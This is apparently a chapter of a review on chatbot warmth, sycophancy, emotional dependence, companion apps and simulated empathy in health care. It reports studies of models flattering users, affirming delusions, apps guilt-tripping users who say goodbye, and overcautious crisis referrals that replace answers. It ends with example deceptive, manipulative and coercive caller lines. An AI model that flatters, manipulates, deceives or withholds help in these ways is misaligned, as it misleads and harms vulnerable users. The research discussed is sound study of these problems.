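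Their results do not rule out warmth as a cause of lower accuracy, however. All three models had around eight billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and the small Llama was also the only model whose general knowledge declined in the Oxford experiment. When Shi and colleagues switched to training examples that matched the tests, most of the losses disappeared, but training on uniformly warm replies still lowered all three models' scores on a test of honesty under pressure, by 9 to 23 points. Training on replies whose tone suited the subject led to higher scores on that test in every case. Retraining on chat logs probably explains much of the damage in small models, but warmth remains the better explanation for the gap between warm and cold versions of the large ones.

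They also found that distress can make medical answers worse even in models not trained to be warm. Adding emotional remarks to medical reasoning questions reduced the original Llama's accuracy from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes referred the user to crisis support instead of answering. Excessive caution, like flattery, can keep a frightened person from getting a correct medical answer.

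Sycophancy and coldness are separate failings in newer models, and reducing one can increase the other. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6-Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in conversations where a simulated user pressed for agreement over five messages. An AI judge scored sycophancy separately from failures to acknowledge what the user had shared. Under ordinary instructions, the models were sycophantic in 26% to 64% of the conversations designed to test for it. Of the failures the judge cited, 94% came after the first reply, so a test that stops after one question would miss nearly all of them.

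Instructions to put accuracy first cut Gemini 3.8 Flash's sycophancy from 64% to 7%, but its failures to respond properly to the user's feelings rose from 5.5% to 42%. Pulipaka and colleagues call this the paternalism trap. They then wrote instructions asking for both firmness and proportionate warmth, which cut Gemini's sycophancy to 25% and GPT-6-Astra's from 27% to 8% without making either model colder. The team had tuned those instructions to its own scoring rules and picked difficult scenarios, so the percentages are a poor guide to everyday use. But the results show that a current model can be considerably more honest without being less kind.

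### Agreement without warmth

A model can also be sycophantic when the user hasn't expressed any emotion. Mass General Brigham's *Large Language Models Prioritize Helpfulness Over Accuracy in Medical Contexts* describes a test of five models by the American hospital group's researchers. They first checked that each model could match brand names of drugs to their generic names. Then they made 50 illogical requests, such as asking for a note telling people to avoid Tylenol because of new side effects and take acetaminophen, which is the same drug, instead. The three GPT models complied every time. The model that complied least often, a version of Llama designed not to give medical advice, still did so 42% of the time.

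The models could recall the relevant facts but did not use them. When the researchers told the models that they could refuse and prompted them to recall the facts first, the GPT models refused and gave the right reason in 94% of cases. Fine-tuning two of the models raised their refusal rates to 99–100% without lowering their scores on ten general and medical tests. Although these were older models and simple requests, the result suggests that a developer can correct a specific kind of sycophancy once someone has identified it, but noticing every kind in advance is harder.

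Personal advice can't be checked against a reference work the way drug information can. Cheng and colleagues compared 11 models with people and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's users had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

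The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with either a sycophantic model or one that disagreed with them. On seven-point scales, those who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its replies as better, trusted it more, and were 13% more likely to want to use it again. The effects on judgement were larger in the other two experiments, which used imaginary disputes.

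A warm, human-like style did not change these effects on judgement. Telling participants that an AI had written the advice did not change them either, although participants trusted the advice less when they knew. The harm came from the agreement, so a developer who removed only the friendly tone would not have fixed the problem.

However, it is not clear how much of the difference flattery caused. One group was told they were right and the other that they were wrong, with no neutral group because readers tended to take neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore have arisen because criticism made people more willing to apologise. The experiments also measured intentions after a single conversation, and some participants may have been right about their quarrel. The finding about trust is more troubling for the idea of calibrated trust, because people placed more trust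 in the adviser that had examined their conduct less critically.

### Emotional dependence

Emotional dependence on a chatbot means that the user finds its company or reassurance hard to do without and that it displaces other support. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes such dependence in more clinical terms, as involving craving, an unhealthy pattern of submission, self-deception and persistent negative feelings. A person who returns to a chatbot because it agrees with them or is kind is not necessarily dependent on it. People become attached to pets, diaries and radio presenters, and may miss them badly, without harm to the rest of their lives.

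People can also benefit from an AI they depend on. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes research on companion-app users that identified a group of "satisfied dependents", who reported less loneliness but more problematic use. If asked whether the app helps them, these users would truthfully say yes, and their problematic use would be missed. It is more informative to ask what happens when they try to stop and whom they no longer talk to.

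Estimates of how many people are dependent on AI are rough. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI found signs of heightened emotional attachment in about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, though such attachment may not be dependence. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, found that existing questionnaires on AI dependence matched participants' own reports poorly. Feeling dependent was associated with how often people used chatbots and how their use had changed, but not with how long their sessions lasted.

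The best experiment on how attachment develops separates liking a chatbot from wanting it. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to a version of Llama-70b for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The versions differed in how strongly they sought a relationship, for instance by joking, claiming experiences of their own or showing personal interest in the user. The researchers controlled this precisely by adding a multiple of a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal representation of the text:

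new representation = old representation + λ × steering vector

At λ = 1 the model was very sociable, at 0 it behaved normally, and at −1 it was cold and formal. In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference had shrunk to 4 points. People never found the relationship-seeking versions more helpful, but those versions increased their sadness at the end of conversations by 6 points. That sadness grew over the month, even as people felt less understood. Four weeks of use did not discernibly benefit psychological or social health.

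These changes are modest, and they occurred in people who talked to a chatbot because a study asked them to. Their sadness rose mostly in the last week, when they were about to lose access. It would be a mistake to call them addicted, but people with recognised forms of dependence also want something more while enjoying it less. The experiment also shows a weakness in training on quick ratings, which would have reflected the 11-point advantage in the first session but not its later decline.

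Talking about emotional and personal topics instead of politics also increased reliance on the model by 8.6 points, three times the effect of the relationship-seeking personality. A formal chatbot that people consult about their troubles may therefore encourage more reliance than a charming one that discusses policy. Interviews with 21 users in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (Cao, Laabadli and colleagues, 2026) are consistent with this. Most did not believe that a chatbot could care about them, but they still told it highly sensitive things because it seemed to understand their situation and was useful.

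### Relief from loneliness and distress

*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) cites experiments in which talking to an AI companion temporarily reduced loneliness, especially when users felt heard. It also cites research suggesting that continued use can deepen the isolation that led people to the companion.

Trials lasting several weeks have been less encouraging about AI companionship. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships with other people. With so few participants, the trial could have missed a small benefit or harm.

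*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) had people stop using AI. Their loneliness fell compared with that of people who carried on. The drop was larger among those who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, perhaps because AI had become part of their routines, but it did not vary with how much time people usually spent on AI each day. Long-standing users also differ from newcomers in other ways, and participants knew they had stopped using AI, which may have affected their answers. Because the experiment covered AI use in general, it does not show that AI companionship caused the loneliness.

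Evidence of relief is stronger for chatbots that treat particular symptoms. *Tool or Companion?* (Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira, 2026) cites a national randomised trial in which a chatbot fine-tuned by experts reduced depression, anxiety and the risk of eating disorders. A programme like this can be designed to teach the user something and then become unnecessary, whereas a company that earns money from a companion app through subscriptions or advertising has a reason to keep the user coming back.

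### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Some companion apps respond to a goodbye by trying to keep the user there. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four messages with an app and then said goodbye, 200 times on each of six apps. Two of the researchers classified the replies. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies used at least one emotional tactic, such as telling the user they were leaving too soon, implying the companion would suffer, or hinting at something the user would miss. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellbeing app owned by a public benefit corporation, used no such tactics.

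The audit doesn't show why the apps reply this way. A company may have written such replies into the app's instructions, or the model may have learned them from romantic fiction or from training that rewarded longer conversations. But Flourish shows that a companion app can work without them, and a company that finds its app behaving this way can change it.

De Freitas and colleagues tested the tactics by having 1,161 Americans chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes, say goodbye, and receive either an ordinary farewell or one of the five tactics in reply. After an ordinary farewell, people stayed 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average. After a reply saying that the companion had one more thing to tell them, they stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. All five tactics kept people longer than the ordinary farewell did.

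Curiosity explained the effect of the "one more thing" reply, and anger explained part of the extra messages after all five tactics. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In a sample of those who kept writing, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, and many did so politely, as if they might hurt the companion's feelings. Guilt had no measurable effect, but these people had used the companion for only 15 minutes. Someone who has confided in it every night for a year might react differently to being told that it needs them.

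Eighty extra seconds does little harm to someone with a free evening. It matters more for what it shows about the app's relationship with the user, who has said they want to leave. The app uses the politeness they would owe a friend to keep them talking. Users may not object to gentler tactics. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people manipulative and neutral replies side by side. The participants often took flattery and politeness for normal chatbot behaviour, and some preferred the manipulative replies because they were comforting.

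### People at greater risk

Healthy adults can protect themselves from a chatbot that flatters them or pressures them to keep talking. They can check its answers against what they know, ask someone else, remember that it is a program, or close the app. Children, people in crisis, and people with delusions or dementia often cannot do one or more of these things.

Children have less experience of relationships than adults to compare an AI companion with, and less practice at stopping something they enjoy. They may also take problems to it that a parent or teacher would otherwise have noticed. Cheng and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly a third of American teenagers reported talking to an AI instead of a person about something serious. A companion that always takes a child's side may deprive the child of practice in apologising and compromising, although no long-term study has established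 this.

A person in crisis may have to decide quickly, perhaps alone at night, and may express the same sadness that made the warm models less accurate. An abrupt refusal can also hurt them. Maurich Novelli and colleagues quote a user who said of a chatbot that rejected strong emotion, "it seems like you lost your last chance to talk to people." A safe chatbot therefore has to keep talking with the person while directing them to someone who can help, which is harder to build than one that comforts unconditionally or automatically gives a helpline number.

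Agreement harms people with delusions in a different way, by reinforcing what they believe. A man who believes that his neighbours are broadcasting his thoughts may treat a chatbot's agreement as independent confirmation, act on it, and return with new "evidence" for the chatbot to affirm. Cao and colleagues cite a test of 38 models in which GPT-4o affirmed claims suggesting possible psychosis 68% of the time. GPT-4o is an old model, so this figure should not be applied to current ones. Even a low rate can be dangerous, because someone who asks the same question every day needs only one reply that confirms the delusion.

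Dementia weakens the defences that rely on memory. A woman who learns on Monday that her caller is a machine may have forgotten by Tuesday, so a single disclosure at the start of the service gives her little protection. She may not notice that today's advice contradicts yesterday's, or that she has heard the same appeal to stay on the line many times before.

Some people find it condescending to single out these groups. Many adults with a psychiatric diagnosis or early dementia are competent to choose their own company, and a lonely widower may reasonably prefer a chatbot to having no one to talk to. Some evidence also supports the objection. Cheng and colleagues found that their results held after they accounted for demographics, personality and attitudes to AI, and concluded that almost anyone can be susceptible to sycophancy. A diagnosis doesn't reliably show who is susceptible.

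But flattery can harm some people much more than others, even when they are equally easy to flatter. A healthy user who is wrongly reassured by a chatbot may not make an apology they owe, while a person who is told they were right to stop their antipsychotic medicine may end up in hospital. The harm from following a wrong answer, H in the earlier formula, is much larger for the second person, so the chatbot needs to be more reliable before they can safely act on its answers.

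Whether extra protection is condescending depends largely on whom it restricts. Some rules restrict the company, such as requiring an app to let users leave when they say goodbye, stop affirming delusions and remind users that it is a machine. These rules can apply to everyone, so nobody has to reveal a diagnosis or pass a test to benefit. Locking an adult out of a companion app, or reporting their conversations to relatives, restricts the user and needs a much stronger justification, such as immediate danger or a loss of the capacity to decide. Children are different because adults already make many such decisions for them.

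Taking an AI companion away can itself do harm. When Replika removed its erotic role-play feature, users reported reactions resembling grief, according to De Freitas and colleagues. A company that has encouraged someone to depend on its product therefore cannot end its responsibility by switching the product off. If the user has few other people to talk to, the company would do better to give notice, reduce the contact gradually and help them find someone else before it withdraws the companion.

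## Whether simulated empathy deceives the user

A man with heart failure mentions to a hospital's AI caller that he gets up three times a night, and it replies, "I'm sorry you're going through this." If a nurse said that, he would probably assume that she felt for him. The model produces the sentence because its training made such replies likely, and nobody has good evidence that it feels anything. Some critics therefore consider simulated empathy deceptive. Others think it is ordinary politeness, or that the real wrong is leaving a sick man to talk to a machine.

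### Kinds of empathy

People who disagree about whether AI can be empathetic often mean different things by the word. *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* (Rubin, Arnon and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of empathy. Cognitive empathy is recognising and understanding what someone feels. Affective empathy is sharing the feeling while remaining aware that it is the other person's. Motivational empathy is caring about the person's welfare and being ready to act on it. A nurse who notices that a patient sounds worn out shows cognitive empathy. She shows affective empathy if she feels some of his weariness herself, and motivational empathy if she stays late to ask a pharmacist about his medication.

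Rubin and colleagues expect AI to match or surpass people at recognising emotions, but argue that current systems neither share feelings nor care about anyone. They also argue that human concern is valuable partly because it is scarce. People have limited time and emotional energy and give most of it to those close to them, so someone who receives their concern learns that they matter to the giver. A chatbot would respond just as warmly to anyone, without giving anything up.

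Health care often uses a narrower definition. Empathy there usually means understanding a patient's emotional experience without sharing it, and communicating that understanding (Howcroft, Benford and colleagues, 2026, *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings*). A chatbot that correctly identifies a patient's fear and responds to it might meet this definition. However, the paper also cites a review of such definitions that includes showing some emotional response, such as concern. The clinical definition may therefore still require a nurse to care that her patient is afraid.

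### How people rate AI empathy

In a 2023 study in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, John Ayers and colleagues had ChatGPT answer 195 medical questions that physicians had answered on a Reddit forum. Clinicians who did not know the source of each answer rated 45.1% of ChatGPT's answers as empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the physicians'.

Later studies have mostly found the same. Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025), in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, reviewed 15 comparisons from 2023 and 2024, and the chatbot was rated more empathetic in 13. Both exceptions were in dermatology. Pooling the 13 studies with usable data, they estimated that a chatbot's reply had a 73% chance of seeming more empathetic than a clinician's. A 2026 review, *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, reports a similar pattern across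 eight studies.

These results are about how replies read. The patients who had asked the questions did not rate the answers in any of the 15 comparisons, and clinicians were replying to their own patients with access to their records in only two. Length also affected the ratings, so a busy doctor who cares about a patient may still score badly for a short reply. In one study, raters found ChatGPT's full replies more empathetic than those of plastic surgery staff, but its brief replies were not significantly different.

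The raters in nearly all these studies did not know which replies came from AI. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, tested what happens when people think they know. They reused 65 of the Reddit questions and showed each of 1,454 Americans one question and one reply. They told some readers that a physician had written the reply and others that a chatbot had, whether or not this was true. Average empathy ratings, on a five-point scale, were:

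| Actual author | Readers told "physician" | Readers told "chatbot" |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| Physician | 2.58 | 2.33 |

Readers gave lower ratings when they believed a chatbot had written the reply, but the text made about three times as much difference. An honestly labelled chatbot reply still scored well above an honestly labelled physician's reply. The physicians were volunteers writing to strangers, and many of their answers seemed rushed. Ruben and colleagues also excluded more than 40% of the people they recruited, including those who misremembered the stated author, and the "physician" groups ended up with about twice as many readers. This makes the comparison between labels less reliable than the comparison between texts.

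Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, used only AI-written replies, labelled as either human or AI, to isolate the effect of the label. In nine studies with 6,282 participants, people found the replies more empathic and supportive when they thought a human had written them. The difference came mainly from replies that emphasised sharing the person's feelings or caring about them, which suggests that people accept understanding from a machine more readily than sympathy.

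Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, let participants choose whether each reply came from a human or an AI. In the first three of their four studies, participants chose the human in 57% to 62% of trials but rated the AI's replies higher. The AI led by more than 0.8 points on a seven-point scale when undergraduate research assistants wrote the human replies, but by only about 0.2 points when the human replies were selected for quality and trained crisis responders wrote some of them. Much of AI's apparent advantage may therefore come from comparing it with people who are hurried or unpractised.

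### The deception argument

The argument that simulated empathy deceives users has four premises:

1. Phrases such as "I'm sorry you're going through this" imply that the speaker has a feeling.
2. The system has no such feeling.
3. Users come to believe or expect that it does.
4. Causing this false belief in someone who is receiving care wrongs them.

One objection to the claim that simulated empathy deceives users is that phrases such as "I'm sorry" are conventions and don't imply a feeling. Passengers who hear a recorded apology for a late train don't think the recording feels sorry. Ruben and colleagues reproduce two replies to a frightened 28-year-old with a possible narrowing of the aorta. The physician's reply and ChatGPT's both begin with "I'm sorry", and readers can't tell from the words alone whether anyone felt sorry.

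But many readers seem to treat at least some of these phrases as reports of what the speaker feels. In the experiments by Rubin and colleagues, it mattered who wrote them, especially when the reply claimed to share the person's feelings or to care. Authorship should matter little if the phrases are only conventions, and a general dislike of AI would not easily explain why those replies lost the most.

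Whether simulated empathy deceives the user also depends on its wording. "That sounds exhausting" describes the user's situation and can be true whoever writes it, while "I'm relieved you're back home" describes the speaker's feelings. *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (Babel, Saunderson and Rismani, 2026) ranks systems by how much they claim to be like a person. At the lowest level, a system has no deliberately humanlike features. At the second, it has some but reminds users that it is a machine. Systems at the third level present themselves as having aims of their own, such as a fitness coach that writes "I believe in you!" Those at the top level claim emotions, desires or a lasting self.

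Babel and colleagues would allow the top level only in rare emergencies, for example to tell a suicidal person "I will miss you if you die." Even this exception is doubtful, because a person who sees through the claim may conclude that nobody real would miss them.

Most people who write about simulated empathy assume that the system lacks the feeling it expresses, but some philosophers are less certain. In "Could a Large Language Model Be Conscious?" (2023), David Chalmers put the chance that the language models of the time were conscious below 10%, but took the possibility more seriously for their successors. Babel and colleagues contradict themselves by saying they are agnostic about whether AI can be sentient while calling a machine's claim to selfhood an explicit lie.

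The argument does not require certainty that the system lacks the feeling it expresses. Its second premise can be weakened to say that nobody responsible for the system has adequate grounds for thinking it has the feeling. Developers reward sympathetic wording whether or not any feeling accompanies it, so the wording is not evidence of one. A company whose system tells patients it is relieved therefore has no good reason to think this is true. The company misleads patients even if the system does feel relieved, just as someone who vouches for a used car without inspecting it misleads the buyer even if the car is sound.

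The weakest premise is that users believe the chatbot cares about them, at least for healthy adults who know they are using AI. The users Cao and colleagues interviewed valued having their feelings acknowledged and getting practical advice, but they mostly did not believe that a chatbot could care about them. These users got something they wanted and were not deceived about its source.

Knowing that a system is a machine doesn't remove every false impression. Participants in the studies by Wenger and colleagues knew which replies came from AI, but still judged that the AI had put in more effort than the humans had, though they may only have meant that the text looked careful. *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising* (Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues, 2026) cites older research showing that people apply social rules to machines even when they know the machines are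 not human. The people who politely repeated their goodbyes to a companion app were probably doing the same, which doesn't require believing that the app has feelings.

*Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care* (Rahsepar Meadi, Sillekens and colleagues, 2025), a review of 101 articles, reports concerns that some patients may believe there is a person, or a malevolent force, behind a chatbot even after learning that it is a machine. The labelling experiments measured how empathic replies seemed, not whether readers thought the AI felt sorry, so they cannot show how many users are deceived.

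**Does the false belief wrong the user?** Clinicians also express sympathy they don't feel. Rahsepar Meadi and colleagues note that therapists may perform empathy when they are burnt out or distracted, and that some authors think imitated empathy can be enough to help a patient gain insight. If a surgeon at the end of a long shift tells a patient she is sorry but feels only tired, few people would say she had wronged him.

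Besides telling the patient how she feels, though, she is telling him that she has taken responsibility for his care, which can be true however tired she is. If his wound opens, she has to deal with it or explain why she didn't. Wagner (2026), in *Why care resists coding*, argues that care requires someone who can answer for how they interpret and meet a patient's needs, and that a system that sounds supportive can obscure who that is. On this view, the hospital's caller is much less objectionable if a particular nurse reads its reports and acts on them.

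How serious the wrong is also depends on what users do because they believe the chatbot cares about them. A man who only feels comforted for a minute loses little, but he loses a great deal if he stops calling his sister because he thinks the chatbot cares more than she does. The deception argument is therefore strongest against explicit claims of feeling made to people who are likely to believe them and act on them. It is much weaker against an occasional "I'm sorry" from a system the user knows is a machine.

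### Kreitmair's argument from recognition

The bioethicist Karola Kreitmair has a different objection, which would apply even if no patient were deceived. *The Fundamental Fallacy of “Empathic AI”* (Kreitmair, 2025) discusses Linda, an AI system from the company Hippocratic AI that phones patients who have been in hospital with heart failure. In the company's demonstration, an actor plays Albert, a 74-year-old patient. Linda introduces itself as his AI chronic care manager, so he knows he is talking to an AI. Before turning to his medication, it says it is relieved he is home and asks how many grandchildren he has and what breed his dog is. Captions on the video describe these remarks as expressing empathy and getting to know the patient.

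Hippocratic AI reported that nurses and physicians rated Linda above human nurses at caring about patients and getting to know them as people. Kreitmair points out that these raters had apparently only watched the video. She also argues that Linda can do neither, because it makes no difference to Linda whether Albert lives or dies.

She argues that Albert lacks recognition, in the philosopher Hegel's sense of treating someone as a subject whose reasons count and not merely as an object to manage. In her example, a woman with chest pains and fainting spells wants to postpone a heart test because she is about to fly out to see her son and his new baby. The cardiologist takes her reasons seriously, listening and acknowledging how much her son needs her, but still advises against waiting.

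According to Kreitmair, recognition has at least three necessary conditions:

- **Voluntariness.** The other person must be free to withhold it. If someone dangles a man off a skyscraper until he calls them an equal, his words are not recognition. A chatbot has no choice about its words either, because it is built to produce caring phrases.
- **Consciousness.** Recognising someone requires taking their perspective, which means imagining their situation. She argues that a being could not imagine anything unconsciously unless it had first been able to imagine consciously, and that present chatbots are not conscious.
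- **Mutuality.** Each side must recognise the other. Hegel's example is a lord who demands recognition from a bondsman he regards as an object. The lord gains nothing, because recognition from an object is worthless. A patient likewise cannot wrong a chatbot by insulting it, and cannot get recognition from it.

She then argues that patients are justified in expecting recognition. They are often frightened and vulnerable, and medical ethics already asks clinicians to be honest, respect patients' autonomy and share decisions with them, all of which presuppose recognition. Developers seem to know that patients expect it, since they give their systems names and faces and have them ask about dogs. But a chatbot can offer only what she calls "as-if recognition". She compares using one to giving a potted plant a photograph of a sunny lake when you know it needs water and sun. She concludes that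 most clinical encounters between patients and chatbots are inadequate and unacceptable as a standard of care.

Telling Albert that Linda is an AI prevents one false belief but does not solve this problem, because he still has nobody on the line who can take his reasons seriously.

The first of two objections Kreitmair considers is that some patients prefer chatbots. She accepts this for transactions such as booking an appointment, where nobody expects recognition, but not for most clinical encounters, even when the patient expects no recognition there either. Some people prefer to confide in a chatbot because it won't judge them, but in her view a counsellor's acceptance means something only because the counsellor could have disapproved. A comment quoted in *A bridge, not a destination* (2026), a study of YouTube viewers' opinions on AI therapy, fits this idea. The commenter wrote that healing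 began with a therapist's horror at what had happened to them as a child. Comments like this show what some patients would miss with a chatbot, but not how common such experiences are.

The second objection is that clinicians are scarce and expensive, while systems like Linda cost less than nine dollars an hour. Kreitmair replies that staff shortages don't oblige hospitals to provide inadequate encounters, and that other remedies may exist, perhaps including other uses of AI. She would allow chatbots that answer factual questions, provided they only supplement clinicians and have no human face, personality or sympathetic small talk.

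This reply is the weakest part of her case. A patient at home on a Sunday cannot wait for the hospital to hire more nurses, and a call from Linda may catch a dangerous symptom that nobody else would have asked about. Calling the encounter inadequate doesn't show that the patient would be better off without it. Her argument is stronger as a criticism of a hospital that could afford nurses but chooses to replace them.

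The argument also depends on whether "expect" means to predict something or to be entitled to it. Once Albert knows that Linda is an AI, he can hardly predict that it will recognise him as a person, but he may still be entitled to recognition from the hospital that treated him. In the second sense, the argument still holds after disclosure, but the complaint is that the hospital provided no person. Changing Linda's script would not resolve that complaint, though a visit from a nurse the next day might.

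Her condition of consciousness relies on a demanding idea of cognitive empathy, that of imagining oneself in another person's place. Rubin and colleagues mean recognising and understanding what someone feels, so a chatbot could do well by their definition and still fail hers. If a future system turned out to be conscious, she would have to rely on its lack of freedom, or on people not yet treating it as a subject.

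### Surgery, dementia and peer support

Before a patient consents to an operation, someone has to explain the risks and alternatives and find out what the patient wants. According to *Consent-GPT* (Allen, Earp and colleagues, 2023), surgeons often leave much of this to junior doctors, who commonly lack the time and knowledge to do it well. A patient, well-informed chatbot could therefore improve on what many people now get.

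Suppose a woman deciding whether to have her gallbladder removed tells a chatbot that she is terrified of the anaesthetic. If it replies that it understands completely and is sure she'll be fine, she may stop worrying without learning anything about the risk. Her fear might have been a reason to ask about other treatments. Rudra, who researches AI in surgical consent, worries about this kind of false comfort and about subtle manipulation of the decision. Models trained for warmth also tend to become less accurate when users are sad, so their comforting replies may also be less reliable.

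In *Large language models for surgical informed consent*, Rudra, Balke and colleagues propose limiting chatbots to "passive empathy". The system would recognise signs of fear or uncertainty and alert a clinician to respond, without simulating feelings of its own. They reject "active empathy", which creates the illusion of an emotional bond.

This would avoid most of the deception and answer much of Kreitmair's objection, but only if a clinician has time to respond. The patient should also know that the system will pass on signs of her distress. A chatbot that noticed her fear but never acknowledged it could seem callous, and *Enhancing Patients’ Informed Consent Through AI* (2026) warns that many patients may already find AI-assisted consent impersonal. The chatbot could acknowledge her fear without deceiving her by truthfully replying that many people fear anaesthetics and asking whether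 she would like to speak to the anaesthetist. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* (2026) reports that the evidence on language models in consent comes mainly from simulations and analyses of documents, so it is uncertain how real patients would respond.

A woman with moderate dementia enjoys a nightly call from an AI companion and believes the caller is an old friend. Staff tell her it is a machine, but she forgets. The premise about false belief is clearly true in this case. Rahsepar Meadi and colleagues report that some authors consider this kind of deception especially wrong.

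Whether the calls wrong the woman is harder to settle. Families and care workers sometimes go along with the false beliefs of a person with dementia, because correcting a widow who asks for her husband can make her grieve again each time. If kindness can justify that, it might justify the calls too, but only if they comfort the woman. It would not justify replacing her visitors with a machine or using her trust to sell her something.

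Kreitmair deliberately takes no position on patients who lack the capacity to make decisions. Recognition must be mutual, and a patient who can no longer recognise others as subjects may be unable to take part. She therefore leaves open whether devices such as Paro, a robot seal that responds to people with dementia, can be part of good care.

Kreitmair's argument would therefore exclude people with severe dementia just when they can no longer complain about being left with a machine. In a note, she mentions the philosopher Arto Laitinen's idea of "adequate regard", which a person can give without receiving it back, and doubts that chatbots can provide even that. If a nurse's regard is good for a patient who cannot return it, the patient may lose something when a machine replaces the nurse. Kreitmair's argument still applies in full to the many people with early dementia who can recognise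 others.

In January 2023 Rob Morris, a co-founder of the online peer-support service Koko, announced on Twitter that about 4,000 people had received support written with the help of GPT-3. Volunteers could have the model draft a reply, then edit or send it. Morris reported that recipients rated these messages higher than ones written by people alone, and that response times fell by half. But Koko soon withdrew the feature. Morris wrote that "simulated empathy feels weird, empty," and that the messages no longer worked once people learned a machine had helped write them.

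Critics accused Koko of experimenting on distressed people without their informed consent. Rahsepar Meadi and colleagues cite an article according to which Koko deceived its users by replacing their peers with ChatGPT. Morris described it differently, saying that a volunteer chose to send each message. Accounts differ on how clearly Koko told recipients about the AI.

If recipients did not know, the case that they were deceived is stronger here than with Linda, and it doesn't depend on whether AI can feel. Someone who writes to a peer-support service expects another person to read their message and take the trouble to answer. If that didn't happen, their false belief is about a human being. But a volunteer who reads a draft, agrees with it and sends it may sincerely mean every word, much as people mean the printed verse in a sympathy card. That volunteer could meet Kreitmair's conditions,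 while one who clicked "send" without reading could not, and the recipient cannot tell which of them replied.

### Open and secret placebos

Doctors have faced a similar problem with placebos, treatments such as sugar pills that contain no active drug. A doctor who gives a patient a sugar pill and calls it a painkiller may relieve his pain, but she also keeps him from deciding whether he wants a placebo. If he finds out, he may doubt the next thing she prescribes.

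Placebos can sometimes help without this deception. In a trial published in 2010, Ted Kaptchuk and colleagues gave half of 80 people with irritable bowel syndrome pills openly described as placebos, and explained that placebos can relieve symptoms. After three weeks, 59% of this group reported adequate relief, compared with 35% of those given no pills. In a larger trial that Anthony Lembo and colleagues published in 2021, people who knew they were taking a placebo improved about as much as people who knew only that their pills might be one. Both trials relied on patients' own reports of symptoms, and open placebos have not been shown to cure any underlying disease.

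An AI-written message that appears to come from a peer resembles a secret placebo, while an honestly labelled chatbot resembles an open one. In an experiment by Ruben and colleagues, people imagined themselves as patients and rated replies from a chatbot and from physicians. When they thought a physician had written the chatbot's replies, they rated those replies 1.07 points higher than the physicians' own. With an honest label, the lead was 0.72 points, about two-thirds as large. These ratings are not health outcomes, but they give little support to the idea that simulated empathy needs secrecy to work. Morris's experience at Koko suggests that it does, although he published no figures for how far the ratings fell. If a message comforts people only while they are wrong about who wrote it, the service is relying on a belief that it knows to be false.

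The comparison with a sugar pill is limited because the pill has no active ingredient, while a chatbot's reply may contain an accurate account of the user's problem and good advice, which can help regardless of who or what wrote them. Only the chatbot's claim to feel something is like the pill. A developer can usually remove "I'm relieved you're back home" and keep the question about whether the patient's ankles are swollen.

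Telling a patient that a pill is a placebo also doesn't give it the active ingredient it lacks. A patient with bacterial pneumonia who knowingly takes sugar pills has not been deceived, but he still needs an antibiotic. If Kreitmair is right, Albert is in a similar position when Linda tells him that it is an AI and then asks about his dog.

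## Where persuasion becomes manipulation

A caring voice can also change what a patient does. When the man with heart failure says he plans to stop taking his diuretic, it isn't wrong for the hospital's AI caller to try to change his mind, since a good nurse would try too. But some ways of persuading him largely take the decision away from him.

### Kinds of influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum explain in *Online Manipulation* (2019) that one person can influence another's decision by changing the options or by changing how the other person understands them. Rational persuasion can do either, provided it is open. For example, the caller might explain what the tablet does, or offer the man something he is free to turn down. The table lists five kinds of influence.

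| Kind | How it works | What the caller might say |
|---|---|---|
| Rational persuasion | Gives him relevant reasons to weigh | "The tablet helps keep fluid out of your lungs. An earlier dose might let you sleep. Shall I ask a nurse?" |
| Nudge | Changes how the options are presented but leaves them all open | "I've booked a nurse to ring you at ten tomorrow about the tablet. Just tell me if you'd rather she didn't." |
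| Deception | Gives him a false belief | "Your cardiologist has just read your notes and wants you to carry on." (No cardiologist has read them.) |
| Manipulation | Gets round or degrades his reasoning | "Imagine your granddaughter's face if you missed her wedding." (The caller repeats this whenever he mentions his broken nights.) |
| Coercion | Leaves him no acceptable alternative | "If you stop the tablet, we will end your home nursing visits." |

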